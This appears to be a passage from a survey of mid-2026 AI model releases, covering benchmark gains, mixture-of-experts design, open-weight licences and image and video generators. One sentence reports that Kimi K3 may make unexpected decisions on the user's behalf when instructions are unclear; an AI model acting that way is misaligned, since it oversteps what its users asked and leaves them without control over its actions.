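The size of the improvement depends on who measured it and how. Meta's own scores, as given by van Weelie, rose from 53.0% to 59.3% on DeepSWE v1.1 and from 76.2% to 82.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On Meta's internal benchmark of 440 tasks from its own code, the gain was smaller, from 68.3% to 70.6%. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.2 in Muse Code, so van Weelie expected lower scores outside it. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash does give Muse Spark 1.2 a lower DeepSWE score, 54.9%.

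By contrast, Artificial Analysis's index of agent skills rose by about 9.6 points between the two versions, while its coding index rose by less than one point, according to the agency Tenten. This is surprising because Meta described the release as focused on coding. The training may have improved the model's planning and use of tools more than the code it writes, or much of the gain in coding may appear only in Muse Code.

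Muse Spark 1.2 can take in about a million tokens at once and accepts text, images, video and PDF files. In one of Meta's demonstrations, it spent up to 24 hours improving chip programs and made more than a thousand tool calls. It is weak at reading documents, scoring 16.0% on GDP.pdf, less than half of Gemini 3.7 Flash's score. Willison informally tests each model by asking it to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, and he judged version 1.2's pelican a small but real improvement on the one from July.

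#### Seed 2.1 Turbo

Turbo is the smaller of the two Seed 2.1 models. ByteDance has not disclosed how many weights either model has or whether they share a base with Seed 2.0. The results table in ByteDance Seed's overview of the family compares the two models with competitors but not with the previous version, so readers can't use it to measure the improvement.

The announcement gives one figure for the effect of a training method. An agent operating a computer can either click through the screen as a person would or use commands and other tools. ByteDance Seed used reinforcement learning to teach the model to choose between them, which reduced the average number of steps per task by 16%.

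ByteDance also used Seed 2.1 as an agent in developing its models. The model generated examples for supervised fine-tuning, improved the software for reinforcement learning, and built tests to find weaknesses. Some of these jobs ran for dozens of days. ByteDance presented faster development as the aim, but did not report how much time this saved or which model it trained on the examples.

Turbo scored close to the larger Pro model on some tests and far below it on others. It was slightly ahead on Workspace Bench, a test of finding and using information in office documents (54.7 against 53.0), and on difficult mathematics (88 against 87), and slightly behind on using a terminal (67.6 against 71.0). But on Agent Startup Bench, which ByteDance based on the needs of real start-ups, Turbo scored 54.0 and Pro 68.8. The gap was wider still on TOMATO, a test of understanding motion in video (56.8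 against 79.5). Customers who see only the Seed 2.1 family's top results could easily overestimate Turbo.

The model accepts up to about 262,000 tokens at once, according to OpenRouter. That is roughly a quarter of the limit for Muse Spark 1.2 or Gemini 3.7 Flash. ByteDance acknowledged that the Seed 2.1 models could still improve on the hardest open-ended tasks and advanced research problems.

### What a new base model changes

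Google did not build a new base model for Gemini 3.7 Flash. WION inferred this from the size of the DeepSWE gain, but the gain alone isn't enough evidence, because a large improvement could come from a new base model, better post-training or both. The table compares five recent steps on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 programming tasks.

| Step | Before | After | Change in points | New base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
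| Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash | 37% | 49% | +12 | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash | 48.6% | 65.3% | +16.7 | No |
| Grok 4.5 to 4.6 | 54.0% | 65.9% | +11.9 | No |
| Muse Spark 1.1 to 1.2 | 53.0% | 59.3% | +6.3 | Probably not |
| Grok 4.6 to 4.7 | 65.2% | 71.0% | +5.8 | Yes |

The only step with a confirmed new base model produced the smallest of the five gains. This doesn't mean new base models are of little use, because Grok 4.6 had already solved about two-thirds of the tasks and the rest were presumably harder. But anyone guessing from the gains alone which developer had changed its base model would probably be wrong.

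Google's statement that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash is much better evidence. Both models also have the same knowledge cut-off, March 2026. Google DeepMind doesn't define "based on", and it also describes Gemini 3 Flash as based on Gemini 3 Pro, which is a different line of model, so the phrase may not always mean that two models share a base. But it is hard to read the phrase any other way when it describes two Flash models with the same architecture and data, released 23 days apart. The pattern of gains also suggests a shared base, because a new base model would normally improve knowledge and perception as well as agent work.

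SpaceXAI did replace the base model for Grok 4.7. Cursor's *Grok 4.7 の紹介* describes a larger base, followed by a longer run of reinforcement learning with more problems that take many hours. Musk gave the size as 2.1 trillion weights, 40% more than Grok 4.6 has, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

Grok 4.7 improved most on long tasks. It scored 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of terminal work lasting several hours, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical reasoning, the score rose from 48.5% to 56.7%. SpaceXAI changed the base model and the reinforcement learning at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from these results how much each change contributed.

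Some of the differences also come from reasoning effort. Except on DeepSWE, Cursor's table compares Grok 4.7 at extra-high effort with Grok 4.6 at high effort. On EEBench, a test of designing electronic circuits, the gain in the table is 11 points, from 53.0% to 64.0%. But Grok 4.6 scored 60.0% at extra-high effort, according to its own card, so the gain at equal effort was four points.

Musk planned a gap between Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 that was no longer than the previous gap, even though Grok 4.7 needed a new base model. SpaceXAI must have started pretraining that model well before August, while other staff were still finishing Grok 4.6.

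## Size and published weights: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max, GLM-5.3 and Ling 3.0 Flash

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as Grok 4.6, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max has 2.4 trillion. GLM-5.3 and Ling 3.0 Flash are much smaller. The developers published the weights of all four, so anyone with the hardware can test them without permission. The two largest need at least one server with eight top-end AI chips. On the Intelligence Index, the best of the four came within about three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, but the four were further behind on some of the hardest tests.

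### How a mixture of experts works

All four models are mixtures of experts, a design that lets developers add many weights without much more computation per token.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers (7,168 in Kimi K3), and each layer changes those numbers in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. In the second, a feed-forward network processes the token by itself. A conventional model has one large feed-forward network per layer, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture of experts has many small networks per layer, called experts, and each token goes through only a few.

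Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain 896 experts each. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster, describes what happens to a token in each of those layers:

1. A small set of weights called the router gives each of the 896 experts a score between 0 and 1.
2. The software adds a correction to each score, different for each expert, and picks the 16 experts with the highest totals.
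3. It compresses the token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 and sends the result to those 16 experts. Each one calculates its own output.
4. It combines the 16 outputs in proportion to the experts' original scores, without the corrections, and expands the result to 7,168 numbers again. If there were only two chosen experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the first would contribute 60% and the second 40%.
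5. Two further experts, which process every token, add their outputs to the result.

The corrections spread the work evenly across the experts. Without them, a router can start sending most tokens to the same few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and the chips that hold them idle. The router and the experts learn together during training, and nobody assigns an expert to a subject such as law or chemistry. It is often hard to describe what any one expert does.

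The amount of computing per token depends on the active parameters, the weights that the token passes through. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion of them. Each is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 208 billion operations. If every token went through all 2.8 trillion weights, it would need 5.6 trillion operations, or 27 times as many. Attention adds some operations, especially in long texts.

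The dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* imply that about 97% of Kimi K3's weights are in the 896 experts in each layer. Each expert has three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, or 33 million in total, so the experts across all 92 layers have 2.72 trillion. A token uses only 16 of those experts per layer, which comes to 49 billion weights. The other 55 billion active weights are in the parts that every token uses, such as attention and the two shared experts.

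The memory a model needs depends on its total number of weights. Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits (half a byte) each, so they need about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download is 1.56 terabytes. The 4-bit format also needs scaling factors for small groups of weights, and developers usually keep some sensitive parts at higher precision.

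All the experts have to be in fast memory all the time, even though a token needs only 16 in each layer. The choice of experts changes with every token and every layer, and a busy service processes many tokens at once. If the router spread its choices evenly, a batch of 256 tokens would use about 99% of the experts in each layer.

### Who can run them

The table gives each model's size. The operations and memory figures are calculated from the parameter counts, using two operations per active parameter and half a byte of memory per parameter.

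| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per token | Memory at 4 bits | Longest input in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion | 1.4 TB | 1 million |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 190 billion | 1.2 TB | 262,000, extensible to 1 million |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | About 40 billion | 80 billion | 0.38 TB | 1 million |
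| Ling 3.0 Flash | 124 billion | 5.1 billion | 10 billion | 0.06 TB | 262,000 |

The active parameter count for GLM-5.3 comes from *GLM-5.2*, a page by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Z.AI gave the same count for GLM-5, an earlier model in the family, along with a slightly lower total of 744 billion parameters.

Storing a model's weights at lower precision greatly reduces the hardware needed to run it. *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists 24 Nvidia B300 chips for Qwen3.8 Max at 16 bits per weight, 16 at 8 bits and eight at 4 bits. Each B300 has 268 gigabytes of memory, so eight can also hold Kimi K3, which Dell lists as compatible with one of its B300 servers.

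Fitting the model into memory is only the minimum requirement. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections between them. With 64 chips, each can hold 14 of the 896 experts in every layer and use them for tokens from many customers. In a batch of 256 tokens, each expert receives between four and five on average, so the chip reads that expert's weights from memory once for several tokens. With a single user, it reads the same weights for only one token. A cloud company with thousands of customers can therefore process far more tokens on the same machines than a laboratory that runs the model only for itself.

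That is why most people who use Kimi K3 pay a provider to run it, even though the weights are free. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reported that analysts expected few users to run the model on their own machines because of the computing cost. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies already offering it through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price.

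Many more testers can run the smaller models. In *Ling-3.0-flash*, InclusionAI recommends running Ling 3.0 Flash on four chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or eight older chips with 80 gigabytes each. Within days of GLM-5.3's publication, volunteers had posted compressed versions for smaller machines. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so test results from a compressed copy may understate the original's performance.

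### What changed from each predecessor

Long inputs also require a lot of computation and memory, and all four developers have tried to reduce this. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so both requirements grow with the length of the text. Moonshot's method, Kimi Delta Attention, instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. This needs less computation and memory but can lose details, so Kimi K3 uses it in 69 layers and keeps a form of full attention in the other 24. Qwen3.8 Max uses three layers of a related method for each layer of full attention. Moonshot had published Kimi Delta Attention, and InclusionAI adopted it for 35 of the 42 layers in Ling 3.0 Flash. GLM-5.3 compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones.

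#### Kimi K3

Moonshot's previous generation, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), had 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion were active. Both figures roughly tripled in K3, a year later. Moonshot estimates that its new architecture and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. If so, the company could have matched K2 with 40% of the computing power, but it built a much larger model instead.

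Moonshot compared K3 with the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 32 tests of reasoning, coding and agent work that had scores for all three. K3 came first on nine, including web research (91.2% on BrowseComp) and very long software projects (42.0% on SWE-Marathon). If the three models were equally good, each would come first on about eleven. K3 was weakest on expert knowledge, scoring 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, against 53.3% for Fable 5.

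According to the launch post, K3 trails Fable 5 and Sol overall and is noticeably less pleasant to use. It may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear. The quality of its work can also become "highly unstable" if a harness deletes its earlier reasoning between steps. An outside tester using such a harness could easily mistake this for a weakness of the model itself.

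#### Qwen3.8 Max and GLM-5.3

Alibaba had never published the weights of a Max model before, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. When it released the Qwen3.5 family in February, its largest open model had 397 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as Qwen3.8 Max.

SemiAnalysis reported that Z.AI reworked its training software for GLM-5.3, which shares its base model with GLM-5.2, and more than doubled the speed of its reinforcement learning. The table compares each model with its predecessor, using scores from Qwen and from Z.AI's *GLM-5.3*.

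| Test | What it measures | Qwen3.7 Max | Qwen3.8 Max | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software-engineering tasks | 21.6% | 56.6% | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Toolathlon Verified | Tasks that need many software tools | 49.7% | 72.5% | 59.9% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work in a terminal | 74.5% | 86.6% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 53.5% | 56.2% | 54.7% | 62.5% |

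As with Grok and Gemini, the largest gains were in long coding tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science taken without tools, the score of Alibaba's model rose by only 0.2 points, to 92.6%, though there was little room for improvement.

GLM-5.3 beat Qwen3.8 Max on all four tests with less than a third of the parameters, so size alone is not a reliable way to judge a model.

The downloadable version of Qwen3.8 Max handles only text, while the version Alibaba sells also takes images. The paid version accepts a million tokens by default, includes built-in tools, and can answer without reasoning first, which the downloadable version can't. A safety test of the published weights therefore wouldn't show how the paid version responds to harmful images.

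#### Ling 3.0 Flash

The previous model in this line, *Ling-2.6-flash*, had 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active. InclusionAI made Ling 3.0 Flash larger but cut the active parameters by almost a third. Each token goes through eight of 512 experts per layer, plus a shared one.

InclusionAI mainly compares Ling 3.0 Flash with its own Ring-2.6-1T, an older model about eight times as large. It found that Ling 3.0 Flash, which was trained in more than 10,000 simulated environments for agents, matched or beat Ring-2.6-1T on key benchmarks. Ling 3.0 Flash is strong in competition mathematics, scoring 93.2% on the 2026 AIME, an American contest for school students. But it scored only 22.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, about half of what Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max scored without tools. A small model may not have enough weights to store the specialised knowledge that exam tests.

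### When the weights came out

All four developers sold or offered access to their models before they let anyone download them.

| Model | Release date | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 27 July | After 3 August | More than a week |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3 August, after a preview in July | 12 August | 9 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 25–28 August | 11–14 days |

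The source for Kimi K3's release date is Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, a newsletter article on the model's licence. Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July and released them that day. In the meantime, it worked with cloud partners and the maintainers of open-source software so that the model would run properly elsewhere. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* in The Batch, Moonshot did not at first disclose the number of active parameters, training methods or licence. It published its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), on the same day as the weights.

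Z.AI ran two weeks of security tests because GLM-5.3 had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Italian IT company noze, in an article also titled *GLM-5.3*, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days before the deadline. The same article describes the compressed versions available on 2 September as three days' work, which fits a release date closer to the deadline.

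These delays use up a good part of the time an independent tester has before the next version arrives. A tester who needed the weights of GLM-5.3 could not begin until eleven days after customers started using it.

### What the licences allow

Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI each based their own licence on the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. Researchers can download, run, alter and study all three models for free. The restrictions apply mainly to companies that rent the models to others ("model as a service" in the licences).

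| Model | Who needs the developer's agreement | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Model-renting companies with revenue above $20 million a year | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Model-renting companies and makers of AI work assistants with revenue above $50 million a year | Obtain a separate licence from Alibaba |
| GLM-5.3 | Model-renting companies with revenue above $10 billion a year | Pass a Z.AI security review |

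Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, has the full text of the licence. The $20 million threshold applies to all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, not just what it earns from Kimi K3. Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is already above it. Purely internal use is exempt, as is access through Moonshot or its certified partners. A second clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

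Kimi K2's licence, which Moonshot called "modified MIT", added only the naming clause to the MIT text. As Willison pointed out, the company no longer uses that name and describes K3 as open-weight rather than open source. Outlook Business reported that Moonshot was now seeking a share of what large American cloud companies earn from its model, and that it had already reached revenue-sharing deals with smaller platforms, including the Chinese company Chinasoft International.

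Before Alibaba's licence came out, Open Source For You's *Alibaba To Introduce Revenue Sharing For Qwen 3.8-Max Open Weights* reported a similar plan, under which large cloud providers would have to share their revenue from hosting the model. The published terms require a separate licence above $50 million in revenue, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, and that licence could include a revenue share. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports a naming clause with the same thresholds as Moonshot's.

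Alibaba's licence is broader than Moonshot's in one respect, because it covers AI work assistants. Qwen defines that term in the licence for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work. If the term means the same for Qwen3.8 Max, a company that builds a coding tool on the model could need Alibaba's permission even if its customers never get direct access to the model. Moonshot's licence explicitly excludes such products from its definition of model renting.

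Z.AI's threshold is 500 times as high as Moonshot's, so it affects only the very largest companies. The condition concerns security rather than money, although Z.AI alone decides what the review covers. GLM-5.2 had the plain MIT licence. By noze's reading, the new clause means GLM-5.3 is not open source in the strict sense, but for an ordinary company the licence works like MIT.

### How close the open models came

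Before Kimi K3, the best open-weight model on the Intelligence Index was GLM-5.2, with 51.1 points. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports a score of 57.1 for K3 on the same version of the Index, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 therefore narrowed the gap between the best open-weight model and Fable 5 from 8.8 points to 2.8.

Two more open models reached the same level in August. On the 18th, Artificial Analysis had GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at 60 points each, according to SemiAnalysis. The Batch reported 58 for Qwen3.8 Max, which put it fifth overall and second among open models at the time. The August scores probably come from a newer version of the Index than Fable 5's 59.9, since Kimi K3 itself is unlikely to have improved by three points in a few weeks.

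Z.AI's model card allows a more detailed comparison, because it lists the three open models beside the closed ones.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 Max | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.2% | 88.3% | 86.6% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 66.9% | 67.5% | 56.6% | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| Toolathlon Verified | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 74.9% |
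| AutomationBench | 48.2% | 46.7% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 45.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 28.5% | 27.6% | 27.0% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.2% | 63.9% | 64.5% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1769 | 1682 | 1739 | 1743 | 1730 |

An open model came first on three of the seven tests. GLM-5.3 led one of them, GDPval-AA, which tests professional work. Artificial Analysis ran that test itself, so the result doesn't depend on Z.AI's measurements. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, another outside test, which covers difficult software projects.

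The real gap was probably larger than the table suggests. Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, which testers call a fallback. This happened on 35% of the tasks in Moonshot's run of SWE-Marathon, so K3's lead over Fable 5 on that test may partly reflect Anthropic's caution. On Agents' Last Exam, where Fable 5 has the lowest score in the table, the public leaderboard marks 40% of its tasks as downgraded. These scores fairly represent what a customer would get from Fable 5, but they probably understate what Anthropic knew how to build.

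The open models also fell further behind the closed ones on harder versions of similar tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, all five models are within about two points of each other. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3%, the best result for an open model, while the best closed model in Z.AI's table scored 34.6%. The difference was larger in security work. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws in software, slightly beating both closed models. But on ExploitGym, which requires working attacks, it completed 130 of 869 tasks within the longer time limit, against 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for Sol. Z.AI took the closed models' ExploitGym results from elsewhere, so the conditions may have differed.

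Alibaba and Z.AI both used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5 in their August tables, although Anthropic had released the newer model in July.

Time may be a better measure of the gap than points. Outlook Business reported that Artificial Analysis considered Kimi K3 comparable to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in the second half of April. K3 came out in mid-July, which puts the best open model a little under three months behind OpenAI at that point. Moonshot's results suggest a shorter delay, since K3 beat GPT-5.5 on nearly every test of reasoning, coding and agent work in the company's table. But Moonshot chose those tests, and it ran K3 on many of them in its own harness, Kimi Code, which it recommends as the best for the model.

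## The image and video models

Four of the eleven models generate images or video. Alibaba's Qwen Image 3.0, the more expensive Qwen Image 3.0 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 produce images, and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 produces video with sound. The new versions mainly give users more control through longer prompts, more reference material and better editing. The coding and agent tests for language models don't apply to them, so developers compare them mostly by popular vote.

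### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture in small steps. Alibaba has described the process in detail for its previous model. Zhao, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, set out these stages:

1. A small language model rewrites the user's request as a fuller description, adding details such as lighting and layout.
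2. A second model, which can read both text and images, converts the description into lists of numbers.
3. The software fills a grid with random numbers. The grid is a compressed form of the future picture. For an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, it has 128 by 128 positions with 64 numbers each, a twelfth as many numbers as the pixels themselves need.
4. A large network estimates how to make the grid look less like noise and more like the description, and the software changes the numbers slightly in that direction. It repeats this step 40 times.
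5. A decoder expands the finished grid into pixels.

To edit an existing picture, the software compresses that picture too, and the network works from it as well as from the description.

The network learns to make pictures by removing noise. During training, the software mixes a compressed picture x with noise ξ to get (1 − t)x + tξ. If t is 0.75, the result is one-quarter picture and three-quarters noise. The network receives this mixture and a caption, and training adjusts its weights until it can accurately predict how to get back to the picture. After training on many pictures at every level of noise, it can produce a new picture starting from noise alone.

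Reinforcement learning comes next, as it does for language models. Other models score the pictures for qualities such as beauty, realistic faces and how well they match the request. Zhao and colleagues also trained a faster version that makes a picture in four steps instead of 40, and judged its pictures comparable.

Compression saves a lot of computing but makes small print harder to reproduce. The first Qwen-Image divided each side of a picture by eight, and Qwen-Image-2.0 divides it by 16. The newer model scored 32.8 decibels on a standard measure of how accurately compressed text-filled images can be restored, down from 36.6 for the first model.

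Video generators usually apply the same process to all the frames of a clip together, so a face or a room stays the same from one frame to the next. ByteDance has not disclosed enough to confirm that Seedance does this. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in The Batch, lists the architecture, size and training methods of Seedance 2.0 as undisclosed. ByteDance says that version 2.5 builds on the same system, which generates pictures and sound jointly. SpaceXAI's launch post doesn't describe a method for Grok Imagine Image 2.0 either. That model may not start from noise, since some image generators produce a picture token by token, as a language model produces text.

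### What each model does

In the table, 1K and 2K mean roughly 1,000 and 2,000 pixels on each side of a square image.

| Model | Accepts | Produces | Price | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image 3.0 | Up to 4,500 tokens of text; images | Images at 1K or 2K | About $0.03 per image | 2–5 August (reseller) |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | Up to 4,500 tokens of text; images | Images at 1K or 2K | $0.04 at 1K, $0.075 at 2K | 5 August (reseller) |
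| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | Text; up to 5 images | Images at 1K or 2K | No price per image at launch | 7 August |
| Seedance 2.5 | Text; up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips | Clips of 4–30 seconds with sound | About $0.10 per second at 480p, $0.23 at 720p | 31 July |

#### Qwen Image 3.0 and 3.0 Pro

Qwen-Image-3.0 accepts prompts of up to 4,500 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for Qwen-Image-2.0. That is enough to specify a whole newspaper page or exam paper in one request. According to Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-image-3.0-pro*, the model can write in 12 languages and draw legible text as small as ten pixels high. It may not draw everything in a long prompt correctly, though. Zhao and colleagues found that image models distort or drop more characters as the amount of text grows.

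Qwen also advertised live web retrieval at launch, but Alibaba Cloud lists web search as unsupported for both models.

The two editions accept the same inputs. Alibaba promotes Pro for fine detail and near-photographic quality, and Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-image-3.0* recommends the standard model for producing posters, web pages and similar material in bulk. At Alibaba Cloud's list prices for Beijing, a 2K image costs 0.18 yuan from the standard model and 0.50 yuan from Pro. Customers can send 20 requests a minute to the standard model and five to Pro. The dollar prices in the table are for customers outside China. The Pro prices come from LLM Gateway's *Qwen Image 3.0 Pro*, and the standard price is Alibaba Cloud's Singapore price converted at the same exchange rate.

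The release date of Qwen Image 3.0 is uncertain. LLM Gateway dates the Pro model to 5 August and lists the standard model just before it, but another list places the release in July. The announcement may have come before general access. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 renders full infographic grids and readable ten-pixel text* reported that developers at first needed an invitation to use the API, which would make that stage a preview. But Qwen's announcement linked to its public chat app. If the public could use the model there that day, the announcement was the release, and Qwen Image 3.0 may not belong in the August count.

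#### Grok Imagine Image 2.0

SpaceXAI, the model's developer, announced in *Image 2.0* (2026) on 7 August that it was generally available on the Grok website and in the company's phone apps. The resellers' dates of 8 and 11 August probably refer to the API, which SpaceXAI described on the 7th as "coming soon".

The previous model, Grok Imagine Image, already accepted text and images and produced pictures at 1K and 2K, according to CometAPI's *Tekniske specifikationer for Grok Imagine Image 2.0*. Grok Imagine Image 2.0 is mainly better at typography, layout and editing. Users can change only a selected region, cut a subject out of its background, or combine up to five pictures. Another tool adapts an image to any of nine aspect ratios, from a tall banner to a wide one, and generates content to fill the new frame.

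SpaceXAI had not announced a price for developers at launch, according to tbreak's *Grok Imagine 2.0*. Occasional use was free, but heavier users needed a subscription, which started at 29 dirhams (about $8) a month in the United Arab Emirates.

#### Seedance 2.5

Seedance 2.5 generates up to 30 seconds of video at a time, twice as much as Seedance 2.0, and users can extend a clip repeatedly to reach several minutes. It accepts 30 reference images, ten videos and ten audio clips, up from nine, three and three. Users can supply a rough 3D model to fix the camera's path, or change what happens in a chosen time range of a finished clip. ByteDance Seed acknowledged that complex movement can still look physically implausible and that scenes with several interacting subjects can be unstable.

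The launch fell short of what ByteDance had promised in June. The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model* reported that the model would produce 4K video (about 3,840 by 2,160 pixels) and reach the public in early July. It came out on 31 July. When APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 is live* (2026) announced API access on 28 August, the highest resolution was 1080p, a quarter as many pixels. Seedance 2.0 had gained native 4K in June, according to BestHub's *ByteDance Unveils Seedance 2.5*, so the older model was at first the better choice for 4K video.

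ByteDance charges for video by the token, here a billing unit of 1,024 pixels in one frame. Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* gives the formula: width × height × frames per second × seconds ÷ 1,024. A 720p frame (1,280 × 720 pixels) is 900 tokens, so five seconds at 24 frames per second is 108,000 tokens. CometAPI's *Seedance 2.5 API pricing* gives a rate of $10.70 per million tokens, so the clip costs $1.16 and a full 30 seconds costs $6.93. At 1080p, Segmind's rates work out to about $0.60 per second.

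Using reference videos lowers the rate to $6.40 per million tokens, but their length is billed too. With 30 seconds of reference video, a five-second clip at 720p costs $4.84, more than four times as much as one made from text.

It is hard to tell whether the price rose. Seedance 2.0 cost about $0.14 per second in China in March, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026), but the dollar prices for version 2.5 are for customers abroad. APIYI, which sells both versions, found that they cost about the same on its platform.

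### How votes become a rating

A website called Arena publishes the best-known rankings of image generators. A visitor enters a prompt, sees two pictures from unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena uses many of these choices to calculate each model's Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players.

A model's expected share of wins against another model depends only on the difference between their ratings. If model A is d points ahead of model B, its expected share is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Qwen-Image-2.0 had 1,168 points in April. For a model with 1,268 points, d is 100, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 ÷ 1.56 is 0.64. Voters should therefore prefer that model to Qwen-Image-2.0 in about 64% of pairs.

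In the simplest version of Elo, each result moves both ratings according to how surprising it was. If one vote can move a rating by at most 32 points, the favourite in this example gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat. The ratings settle once the predicted shares match the actual votes.

Small leads mean little without many votes. A model ten points ahead should win 51.4% of pairs, and distinguishing that from an even match with reasonable confidence would take nearly 5,000 votes between the two models. Ranks also go out of date quickly. On 7 August, SpaceXAI reported that Grok Imagine Image 2.0 ranked second in both image generation and editing, and The Next Web's *Grok's image tools get a professional upgrade* named OpenAI's gpt-image-2 as the leader on both leaderboards. Three days later, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 took second place on Arena, so Grok had probably dropped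 on at least one of them. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a newer generator on 8 September.

A single rating also doesn't show what a model is good at. Qwen-Image-2.0 was ninth in the world in April, well behind the leaders. Yet in examples that Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba published, it wrote long passages of Chinese almost without error, while gpt-image-2 made frequent mistakes in one example and filled parts of another with illegible characters. The team chose these examples, so they don't show how often this happens. But a designer of Chinese posters could reasonably prefer Qwen-Image-2.0 for its handling of long Chinese text, which most voters' prompts would never test.

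Voters judge what they can see in a few moments, so they may miss a wrong date on a poster or an impossible machine in a diagram. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* describes such errors as a general weakness of image models. A vote on one pair of pictures can't show whether a model keeps a character's face the same across twenty scenes, and it doesn't account for price. Developers also train on human preferences, as Alibaba did, so a model can climb the ranking by learning what voters like without becoming more accurate. Elo scores are relative, so the top model could still fail at a task if all its rivals fail at it too.

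### Safeguards for rights and likenesses

None of the three companies mentioned protections for copyright or real people's likenesses in its launch post or product pages for these models, though they may have had some, including any the law required. The omission matters because the new features make copying easier. Seedance 2.5, for example, can keep the appearance and voice of several people consistent, using pictures and recordings that a user supplies.

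ByteDance had announced safeguards for Seedance 2.0, the previous version. Pressure from Hollywood delayed that model for weeks, according to The Next Web, and CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) reported that the API opened worldwide only after the company had set copyright protection standards. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes how the model added an invisible watermark and blocked real faces and copyrighted characters in CapCut, ByteDance's video editor. ByteDance may have kept these measures in version 2.5, but blocks in CapCut don't necessarily cover customers who use the API. In June, ByteDance announced a commercial platform for copyrighted material alongside Seedance 2.5.

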